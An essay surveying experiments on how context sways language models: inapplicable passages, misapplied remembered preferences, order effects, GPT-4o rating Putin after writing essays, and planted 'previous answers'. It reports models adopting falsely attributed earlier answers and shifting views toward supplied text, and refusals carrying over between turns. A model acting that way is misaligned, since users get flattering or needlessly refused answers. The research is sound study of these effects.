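Text can be true and on the right subject but still have no bearing on the question. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, wrote 959 multiple-choice questions to test how models handle such text. A question might ask for California's minimum wage at the start of 2015. The researchers could then supply any of these passages:

- a correct passage, giving the 2015 wage
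- a true passage that does not apply, giving the 2016 wage and saying that it is for 2016
- a false passage, giving the 2016 wage as the wage for 2015

The true but inapplicable passage and the false passage point to the same wrong answer. The researchers tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, without reasoning, and looked at questions that each model could answer correctly with no passage. The true but inapplicable passage led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the false passage.

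Following the false passage is easier to defend than following the inapplicable one, because people usually supply a passage they think is accurate, and a model's memory can be wrong or out of date. The passage about 2016 is no reason to change an answer about 2015. It had much less effect than the false passage, as the inference reading predicts, but it should have had almost none. Much of that effect came from one model, OLMo 2, which followed the inapplicable passage 72.8% of the time, compared with an average of 20.6% for the other five.

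Models sometimes failed to identify passages that didn't apply. When asked in a separate conversation whether these passages applied, they answered correctly for only 62.4% of them. But even when a model classified a passage correctly, it chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. As with the unreliable sources, models could identify some passages they should not rely on but did not always answer accordingly.

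Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the harm from the inapplicable one, reducing the error rate to 0.9%. The false passage still misled the models 21.0% of the time. They chose the wrong answer in 38.1% of cases when the false passage came first, compared with 3.9% when the correct passage did.

The prompt gave no reason to trust the first passage more than the others. A model could have learned to favor the first passage from search results, which usually list the best match at the top, and the habit may often be useful. But Wang, Chu and colleagues note that the model may instead have favored the passage closest to the question. Their prompt put the question above the passages, so the first passage was also the closest, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

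They also told the models to use only passages that applied, and otherwise to say that they had insufficient information. With the inapplicable passage, wrong answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models mostly declined to answer, as instructed. However, accuracy also fell from 98.7% to 91.3% when the models had only the correct passage, so the instruction made them more cautious without making them reliably better at judging relevance.

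### A user's preference in the wrong situation

Many chatbots now keep notes on what their users like. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can identify when a note should affect the answer. Each of its 1,227 pairs places one remembered preference and one request in two situations. The preference is true in both but should guide the answer in only one. In the other, the recommendation may be for somebody else, or the user may lack the time or money.

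For example, suppose a user who likes only hand-poured, single-origin coffee asks what to buy from a market stall. The user's wristband has plenty of credit in one case and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

Eight recent models did the task by choosing from four prepared replies and, in separate conversations, by writing their own. A model succeeded on a pair of situations only if it handled both properly.

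| Model | Success when choosing | Success when writing | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
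| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The models' choices among the prepared replies depended on the situation, as they should. When Lu and colleagues removed the description of the situation, the models applied the preference about equally often in both cases. But the models largely lost this ability when they wrote their own answers. Even on pairs where a model had chosen both replies correctly, it used the preference in both written answers at least 71.8% of the time. The prepared replies may have helped by showing the models that they could ignore the preference.

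The written answers are harder to score, and the strict standard probably makes the models look worse than they are. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when given prepared replies. When it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. A second model scored this as a failure, but a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree with the advice. The researchers also left out answers that covered both possibilities, such as "choose X if alone, but Y if with company".

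Such cases would have to be very common to explain the whole gap, though, since most models succeeded on fewer than one pair in six. A stricter prompt explaining that a preference can be true without being applicable raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate in writing replies from 17.9% to 26.8%. Shortening the list of memories made no consistent difference when the models chose from prepared replies, so they were not simply losing track of a long list.

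The inference reading therefore describes these models' abilities more accurately than their usual behavior. They can work out that a note about the user doesn't apply, but it still tends to affect what they write. An earlier remark in a preference test could likewise influence a model that knows the remark is irrelevant.

### Persuasion and incidental reading

The relevant text so far has been short, but Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied long conversations and documents in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked each model for its view, gave it something to do, and asked again. They also gave the model tasks in which its choice of action implied a view, as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

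Some of the activities were meant to change the model's mind. In a debate, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or disagreed about whether to answer a risky request. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to convince another, using an assigned technique such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. Other activities exposed the model to a political outlook without asking it to change its mind. The model read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, or researched them itself, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

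The table shows the share of stated views and actions that changed in two of the models.

| Activity | GPT-5, views | GPT-5, actions | Claude Sonnet 4, views | Claude Sonnet 4, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Deliberate persuasion changed more answers than incidental exposure did, but the two were tested on different questions. A model's answers about gun control may be harder to change than its answers about an unfamiliar moral dilemma, so the table does not show that persuasion itself has a stronger effect.

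A reasonable agent changes its mind after a good argument, so the large shifts in debate are evidence of incoherence only if bad arguments work about as well as good ones. Geng and colleagues compared five persuasion techniques but did not vary the quality of the arguments. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its views when given facts and between 60.8% and 65.7% with the other techniques. The technique hardly mattered for GPT-OSS-120B, which changed 24.4% of its views when given facts and the same share when told which respected people held the view being argued for. This is only weak evidence that the model ignored the quality of what it was told, since the answer to a moral dilemma may not depend on facts.

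The results for reading are harder to explain as inference from evidence. Models' stated views generally moved toward the politics of the books they read. If specific facts or arguments had caused this shift, masking the sentences most relevant to a survey question should have reduced it. The researchers masked up to 200 such sentences and found no consistent reduction. With conservative books, for instance, Grok 4's rate of change stayed between 83% and 90%.

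The method for finding relevant sentences measured only similarity of meaning, so the arguments that mattered may not have been removed. The rest of a book also reveals its author's outlook. A model might infer that a user who supplies conservative books is conservative. That inference would be sound, but it would be a poor reason for the model to change its own view. Alternatively, hundreds of pages on tradition and order might lead the model to give those considerations more weight, as the construction reading suggests. Telling the model that a program had picked the books at random would help separate these explanations, because the books would no longer be evidence about the user but would still raise the same considerations.

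### Order effects that come from how models read

Some order effects come more from the way a model processes text than from inference or preference. Most chat models use a causal mask, which, as MIT News explains, means they process each word using only the words before it. If a prompt puts the answer options before a passage, the model processes the options without information from the passage.

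In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models reading-comprehension questions with the passage either before or after the question and options. Accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last. Leaving out the passage gave about the same accuracy as putting it last, so the models made almost no use of the passage in that position.

They considered two other explanations. One was that the models had rarely seen this format in training, but including five examples of it in the prompt raised accuracy by only about 3 points. The other was that a long passage made the models forget the options, but the models could repeat the options at least as accurately when the passage came last.

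Several results point to the causal mask instead:

- Older models such as BERT, which process text in both directions, showed almost no difference between the two orders.
- Blocking the connections from the options back to the passage lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5% even when the passage came first.
- Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%.

The final answer can draw on both the options and the passage, but the model processed the options before it saw the passage and cannot revise that processing. The loss was 6 or 7 points with short passages and over 20 with longer ones. Ok and Lee tested only models of up to 9 billion parameters.

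The same limitation could affect answers to preference questions. Suppose a model ignores a user's circumstances when a researcher describes them after two tasks, but takes them into account when they come first. The order carries no information that could justify the change, so the change isn't a reasonable inference from context. But the model may still have a stable preference between the tasks, because it may have overlooked the circumstances when they came second. A researcher could test whether the limitation causes the effect by putting all the background before the options or by repeating the options at the end.

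The same design may explain why models often favor whatever comes first. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models to recall lists. A network that processes text only from beginning to end recalled the start of each list almost perfectly and tended to begin its recall there. T5, which can read its input in both directions, was about equally likely to begin at any position in the list.

The timing of the question also matters. People may give more weight to early or late evidence, depending partly on whether they revise their opinion as each piece arrives or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that timing changes models' biases in the opposite direction from people's, and that position biases are stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. The same order effect may therefore have different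 causes in a model and a survey respondent. Researchers comparing the two should ask the question at the same point in both.

Other evidence on newer models is more encouraging. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), position bias is pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, but models that reason at length show almost none. This makes sense if the causal mask partly causes the bias, because a model that reasons in writing can restate the options after it has read everything else.

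Reasoning does not always remove the effect. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared an original research design with a version containing a planted flaw, and often picked the original in only one of the two orders. These correct picks were mostly not guesses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92.0% of the time, so it could find the flaw, but whether it did depended on which design it read first. Even when models were right in both orders, several were less confident and reasoned for longer if the original came second.

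*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that the same piece of evidence changed four models' beliefs more when it came first among ten items, the other nine of which were neutral text. Reasoning reduced this bias by about half a deciban, a change of roughly 12% in the odds.

### The same history, chosen or drawn at random

These experiments change the content of the context, its source or its order. None of them keeps the conversation the same and varies whether the model is told that the user chose it or that a program drew it at random. Schwarz and his colleagues did something similar with people by attributing the same personality description to either a psychologist or a computer.

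The earlier example of the sales table and the letter would work well for models. The model sees several questions about rounding and missing entries, and then the user asks which task it would rather do. A note at the top says one of the following:

- The user asked these questions earlier today.
- A program drew these questions at random from the user's own past conversations.
- A program drew these questions at random from strangers' conversations.

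Another group of sessions has no earlier questions, as a baseline. If the model is drawing inferences, the questions should push it toward the table most when the user has just asked them, less when they come from the user's past, and hardly at all when they come from strangers. On the construction reading, questions from strangers could still affect a close choice by priming the model for numerical work, but they should not affect a choice where one option is strongly favored. The incoherence reading gains the most support if the shift is the same size whatever the note says and extends to choices that are not close.

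The researcher should also ask the model, in separate sessions, how likely the user is to need the table. Suppose that when the earlier questions came from strangers, this probability returns to 50%, but the model still picks the table more often than it does with no earlier questions. Then its belief about the user's needs cannot explain the remaining shift. Asking the model where the questions came from would show whether it understood the note, which matters because models in other experiments often recognized a fact without using it.

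The note should come before the questions, because the causal mask keeps the model from using a later note while it processes them. The note should also be true, so the program has to draw the questions at random.

However, a model might treat "at random" as a hint to ignore the questions and follow it without inferring anything. The version with the user's own past conversations helps test for this. Those questions are also chosen at random, but they are still evidence of the kind of work the user does. A model that merely followed the hint would ignore them as completely as it ignored the strangers' questions.

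The experiment would need many different sets of earlier questions, because repeating one set would show only how the model responds to that set. With 400 sets under each note and one answer per set, the margin of error on a difference between two notes would be about 7 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a 20-point shift, but the experiment could miss a smaller influence from the strangers' questions.

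## When a model's own earlier answer changes its next one

A user's earlier questions can be evidence about what the user needs, but a model's own earlier reply adds no outside evidence. A model that changes its answer because of that reply seems to be treating it as new evidence. But ignoring earlier replies can also be a mistake, because an agent that ignores its past choices can make a series of trades that each look reasonable and end up with something worse than it started with.

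### Writing an essay and then rating its subject

Psychologists have long studied a similar effect in people. In an induced compliance experiment, a researcher gets someone to argue for a position they reject, then measures whether their own view has moved toward it. Leon Festinger attributed such shifts to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people can relieve by changing those beliefs. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* recounts that early researchers came to regard choice as necessary for the effect. Someone who was ordered to argue for the position can blame the order, so they have no need to change their mind.

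Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran this kind of experiment on GPT-4o. Their first study had 150 conversations. In 50, the researchers asked for an essay of about 600 words arguing that Vladimir Putin is either a good or a bad leader. They told GPT-4o that it was free to choose a side, but that they already had some essays against Putin and needed more in his favor. In another 50, they said they needed essays against him, and in the last 50 they asked for an essay about the normal distribution.

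The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and added, "Please do not base your answers on the prior task". GPT-4o rated Putin on four seven-point scales, covering his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so no rating could affect another. GPT-4o rated Putin much higher after praising him than after criticizing him, and the control group's ratings fell in between.

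The second study had 900 conversations and added a version that gave the model no choice, in which the prompt said "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin", or the same with "negative". The table shows the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| In favor of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
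| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between the two Putin essays | 1.76 | 2.32 |

The essay had a large effect in both versions, and the nominal choice widened the gap in ratings by about a third. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher, and his effect on Russia two points higher, after choosing to praise him than after choosing to criticize him. The researchers found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

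Lehr and colleagues also report the gap as an effect size (Cohen's d) of 3.23 without a choice and 4.18 with one, and describe these figures as far larger than any found in people. That comparison is misleading because Cohen's d divides the gap by the spread of ratings within each group, and in a human experiment that spread includes people's disagreements about Putin. Here it includes only the variation between repeated answers from one model. In one pilot study, a gap of about three points gave a d of 7.9 because the standard deviation within each group was less than half a point. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same gap would give a d of about 2.

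The extra shift when the model had a choice was about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Better essays might have caused it, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin. Adjusting for the ratings reduced the extra shift only from 0.56 to 0.53. This check is weaker than it looks, because Claude would not rate praise of Putin as persuasive, so the researchers instead asked how satisfying each essay would be to a reader who already agreed with it.

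The choice effect was also less consistent than the main effect. Most of the 12 pilot studies supported it, but a few did not clearly do so, particularly those with a weaker contrast between the prompts. In the first pilot, having a choice lowered the rating of Putin's leadership from 2.9 to 2.1 after a critical essay, but made no significant difference after a favorable one.

### Whether the effect requires a self

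Lehr and colleagues consider a simpler explanation, that favorable text in the context window makes favorable text more likely later. They accept that this may account for part of the shift but argue that it cannot explain why choice matters. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of the human sense of self, though they do not claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

In a published letter, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object that the context window is not a rival hypothesis, because everything a model does in a conversation depends on the text in that window, including the sentence offering a choice. Small, arbitrary changes to a prompt often have large effects on a model, and nobody takes those effects as signs of a self.

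This objection is a fair reply to the argument for selfhood, because the two prompts differed in more than choice. One contained the words "I insist" and the other mentioned a shortage of essays. But the objection does not settle whether the shift was reasonable, just as knowing that every human judgment depends on brain activity does not settle which judgments are sound.

Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first study three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user's message supplying it in others. They used the chat website, then the programming interface, and then a single message containing the whole exchange, with labels showing who had written what. In all three versions, the ratings followed the slant of the essay, whoever wrote it. A model cannot be reconciling its attitude with its own behavior when someone else wrote the essay, so dissonance is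 not needed to explain the main effect. The letter does not test the choice effect, however, because the first study offered a choice in every conversation about Putin.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny treating GPT-4o as a person, since they had described it as mimicking dissonance. They also present new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence.

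Whom an earlier answer is attributed to can matter a great deal. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a seven-point scale running from one option to the other. They recorded each model's usual answer, then presented the dilemma again with a different answer, described as the model's own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. The table shows how often three of the models then gave the planted answer a higher probability than their usual one.

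| Model | "Your" previous answer | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The effect was much weaker in the other five models, most of them newer. When the prompt presented the planted answer as their own, they adopted it 12% to 42% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was the least affected. Adoption rates for their own supposed answer and another AI's differed by 5 to 27 percentage points. In a follow-up test of the wording on four models, the word "your" accounted for most of the effect, although GPT-4o responded strongly only to the full phrase "Note that your previous answer was".

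The two sets of results are compatible. A 600-word essay contains arguments and a tone that can influence a model regardless of who wrote it. A bare number on a scale contains neither, so the model has little information besides the label.

The models' ranking of these sources is hard to justify as a good use of evidence about the dilemmas. If the question is which option is right, another AI's answer should usually count for more than the model's own, because it is closer to an independent opinion. The ranking makes more sense if the model takes the question to be about its own view, since its previous answer is then relevant and the user's is not. But GPT-4o was among the models that gave the most confident answers before the researchers planted anything, so a report that it once answered differently should have looked like a mistake or an unusual reply.

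Wang and Koch also report that models that had adopted the planted answer often kept it after reading an argument for their original answer. Seven of the eight models still favored the planted answer in 26% to 47% of these cases. But the prompt containing that argument also repeated the false claim about the previous answer. The result therefore shows the effect of a false claim alongside an opposing argument, not whether a model keeps its new answer once the claim is removed.

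### What a free choice reveals about the author

The choice effect in the Putin experiment could also come from inference. In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory as an alternative to dissonance theory. It holds that people infer their own attitudes partly from their behavior and its circumstances, much as they would infer someone else's, without any discomfort being involved. An essay that someone chose to write is better evidence of their attitude than one they were ordered to write, so it should have a larger effect on what they think they believe.

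Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an author admires Putin, and then learns that the author wrote in Putin's favor.

- If admirers make that choice 80% of the time and critics 20%, the chance that the author is an admirer rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%.
- If the researchers say they need favorable essays, so that 98% of admirers and 90% of critics write one, it rises only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90), or 52%.
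- If they order a favorable essay and everyone obeys, it stays at 50%.

The experiment resembles the second case. GPT-4o rarely refused to write what the researchers wanted, and they discarded and reran the conversations in which it refused. If a model nearly always does what it is asked, its compliance is almost no evidence of its attitudes. The inference goes in the right direction, but on these assumptions the resulting change should be tiny. GPT-4o may have responded to the words "freely choose" without accounting for how little freedom the rest of the prompt left it.

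Self-perception also cannot explain most of the shift. An essay written under orders is no evidence of its author's attitude, yet when GPT-4o had no choice, the gap between the two groups was still 1.76 standard deviations, about three-quarters of the gap when it had a choice. An essay from the user also moved GPT-4o's ratings, which should not have happened if GPT-4o had been inferring its attitude from its own behavior.

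The instruction to ignore the essay makes the defense even harder. The researchers included it partly so that GPT-4o would not assume they admired Putin and try to please them. They also asked for its "true perceptions", and a defender of self-perception could argue that a freely written essay is evidence of those. But in the same sentence they told GPT-4o to rely on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world, so even a sound inference from the essay would have gone against their request.

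That defense would be more plausible if GPT-4o had no other basis for its rating. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, which surveys research on how avatars change their users' behavior, self-perception theory best fits cases where a person's inner state is vague. In the first pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership at almost exactly 4 after writing about the normal distribution, and its ratings varied little, so it had a steady answer without writing an essay about him. However, 4 meant "neither good nor bad", so the steady ratings could reflect a habit of neutrality on political subjects instead of a settled judgment.

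The construction reading accounts for the main effect more easily. An essay in Putin's favor puts his supposed achievements into the context window, where they may count for more in the next answer, regardless of who wrote the essay or whether anyone requested it. Telling the model to ignore the essay does not remove them. Some movement is understandable, because rating a leader overall means weighing very different things against each other. But that does not easily justify swings of 1.5 and two points on a seven-point scale, given that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to set the essay aside.

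It is also uncertain whether people show the choice effect that GPT-4o supposedly shares with them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a large replication in which students wrote essays in favor of raising tuition fees. Writing the essay changed their attitudes, but students who had a choice changed no more than those who did not. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, discusses the possibility that the researchers failed to make the students feel that they had a choice. If the replication is right, GPT-4o's behavior may be closer to textbook descriptions of people than to how people actually behave.

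### Refusals and errors that recur

A model's earlier behavior may also carry over in ordinary conversations, without artificial setups such as essays and planted answers. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied models giving false answers, refusing requests and going along with the user's opinion. They gave three open models sequences of questions on similar topics, with 100 conversations for each model and set of questions.

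Their main measure adds two probabilities. For refusals, these are the chance that a model refuses if it has just refused, and the chance that it answers if it has just answered:

T = P(refuse | refused) + P(answer | answered).

The two add up to 1 if the previous turn makes no difference and 2 if the model always does what it did last time. The sum averaged 1.31 over all the sets of questions. Refusals were the most persistent, at 1.57 and 1.59 in two sets of questions, and false answers the least, at 1.12 and 1.13. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers did not test for refusals, the sums were between 0.99 and 1.40.

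For the second measure, Simhi and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity at the start of every answer as a list of numbers, and averaged it separately for answers with and without the behavior. The angle between the two averages was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals but only 6 to 14 degrees for false answers. Across models and sets of questions, larger angles went with more persistent behavior, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

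When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, the angles stayed about the same but most of the persistence disappeared. They conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation.

But there is a simpler possibility. Similar questions tend to get similar answers even from a model with no memory. Suppose a model refuses 90% of questions on dangerous topics and 10% on harmless ones, whatever it did before, and that half the questions are of each kind. If neighboring questions always share a topic, the chance of a refusal after a refusal is

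(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82.

The probability of an answer given the previous one is also 0.82, so T is 1.64 even when earlier answers have no influence. Shuffling the questions lowers T to 1.

Simhi and colleagues addressed this by comparing Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same question after different histories. By their figures, T is then between 1.03 and 1.20, with values of 1.17 and 1.05 for the two sets of questions about refusals. These tests used fewer questions and only one model, so the results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that history itself accounts for a modest part of the persistence.

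Some of the remaining carry-over may be sensible. If a user has just asked how to make a weapon, a model has reason to be more careful with a borderline question about chemicals. The evidence for caution is the user's request rather than the model's refusal, and that request should matter less after the subject changes. There is no similar justification when a wrong answer to a trivia question makes the next answer more likely to be wrong, though carry-over was weakest on trivia questions.

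### When an earlier choice should count

So far, the earlier answer has mattered only as possible evidence. It can also matter because of what the agent gave up. Take the apartment hunter from earlier, who values a point of location at w points of size, where w is somewhere between two and three. Consider three apartments, scored for location and size:

- A is (5, 5).
- B is (4, 7.5).
- A-minus is (5, 4.9), the same as A but slightly smaller.

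Her values do not determine whether A is better than B, or whether A-minus is better than B, because the differences (w − 2.5 and w − 2.6) may be positive or negative. But A is better than A-minus by 0.1 for any value of w.

She starts with apartment A, and someone offers her B in exchange. Her values allow either answer, and she accepts. Then someone offers her A-minus for B. Her values again allow either answer, and she accepts. She now has a worse apartment than the one she started with, although neither trade was a mistake by itself. If she decided each time by tossing a coin, this would happen a quarter of the time.

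Someone needs to remember what she used to own only if her preferences are incomplete. If her exchange rate w were exactly 2.5, A and B would be worth the same to her and A-minus would be worth less than either, so she would turn down A-minus even if she didn't know she had once owned A.

McKenzie and colleagues report that Shlomi Sher and others worked out in 2025 how a rational agent should make arbitrary choices of this kind. On their analysis, the agent's choices must depend partly on its history. In the apartment example, a person who gave up A should refuse A-minus, while a person who has only ever had B may accept it. Both face the same offer and may have the same values and the same beliefs about the apartments, but they have good reason to answer differently.

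When the apartment hunter's values don't rank an offer against what she has, she could protect herself by turning it down if it is worse than something she gave up. She could also refuse every trade that isn't a clear improvement, in which case she would never have left A. Or she could let her first choice limit the exchange rate. After taking B over A, she would act as if w were no more than 2.5, which makes B better than A-minus.

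McKenzie and colleagues say that the analysis helps explain several habits that psychologists have usually treated as biases, including people's attachment to what they already have and coherent arbitrariness. The students whose first price for a keyboard depended on their social security number, but who then priced other products consistently with that first price, were doing something like settling the exchange rate.

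A third is the sunk cost effect, in which people stick with a project because of what they have already put into it. Suppose a writer cannot rank finishing a novel this year against finishing a memoir. She spends two months on the novel and then considers switching. The memoir would now be worse than if she had started it in January, because she has two months less to work on it. This worse memoir is her A-minus, so she has a reason to carry on with the novel that she would not have if she were starting fresh.

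This defense applies only when an agent uses its history to choose between options that its values leave unranked. It never justifies keeping something when a better option is available. It does not cover GPT-4o's ratings of Putin, because writing the essay did not use up any option, so a higher rating afterward did not protect GPT-4o from any loss.

The narrow scope also limits the harm a false record can do. If someone falsely tells the apartment hunter that she once gave up A, her rule makes her keep B and refuse A-minus, which her values already allowed. The false records in Wang and Koch's experiment had a much larger effect on GPT-4o, since they usually displaced an answer it had given with confidence.

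### Why separate conversations offer no protection

A model can apply such a rule only if it has a record of the earlier trade. Suppose a user asks an assistant to manage a hotel booking. On Monday the assistant exchanges room A for room B. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, the hotel offers A-minus for B. Nothing in Tuesday's conversation shows that the user ever had A, and A-minus would be an acceptable choice for someone who had B all along. The assistant could therefore act reasonably in both conversations and still leave the user with a worse room than the original.

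Better reasoning on Tuesday would not help, because the model doesn't have the missing fact. The software could supply it by saving notes on past trades. Alternatively, the model could break every tie the same way, for example by always treating a point of location as worth 2.5 points of size. That works without a record, but it amounts to giving the model a complete ranking, and it fails if the wording or order of the options changes how the model breaks the tie. The model could also refuse every trade that isn't a clear improvement, which would work as long as each prompt correctly states what the user has and the same policy was followed in every earlier conversation.

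The same gap affects experiments that put each question in a new conversation. If a model trades A for B in one conversation and B for A-minus in another, we learn that it finds each trade acceptable, but not that it would make the second trade if it could see that it had made the first. A researcher could test this by offering A-minus for B to a model that has just traded away A and to one that started with B. A reasonable agent should refuse in the first case and may accept in the second.

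A model that just repeated its last choice would also refuse in the first case. The researcher could detect this by offering an apartment scored (5, 6) instead. That apartment beats B by w − 1.5, which is positive for every rate between two and three. An agent that remembers its history for good reasons should therefore take it, whereas a model that is only repeating itself will stay with B.
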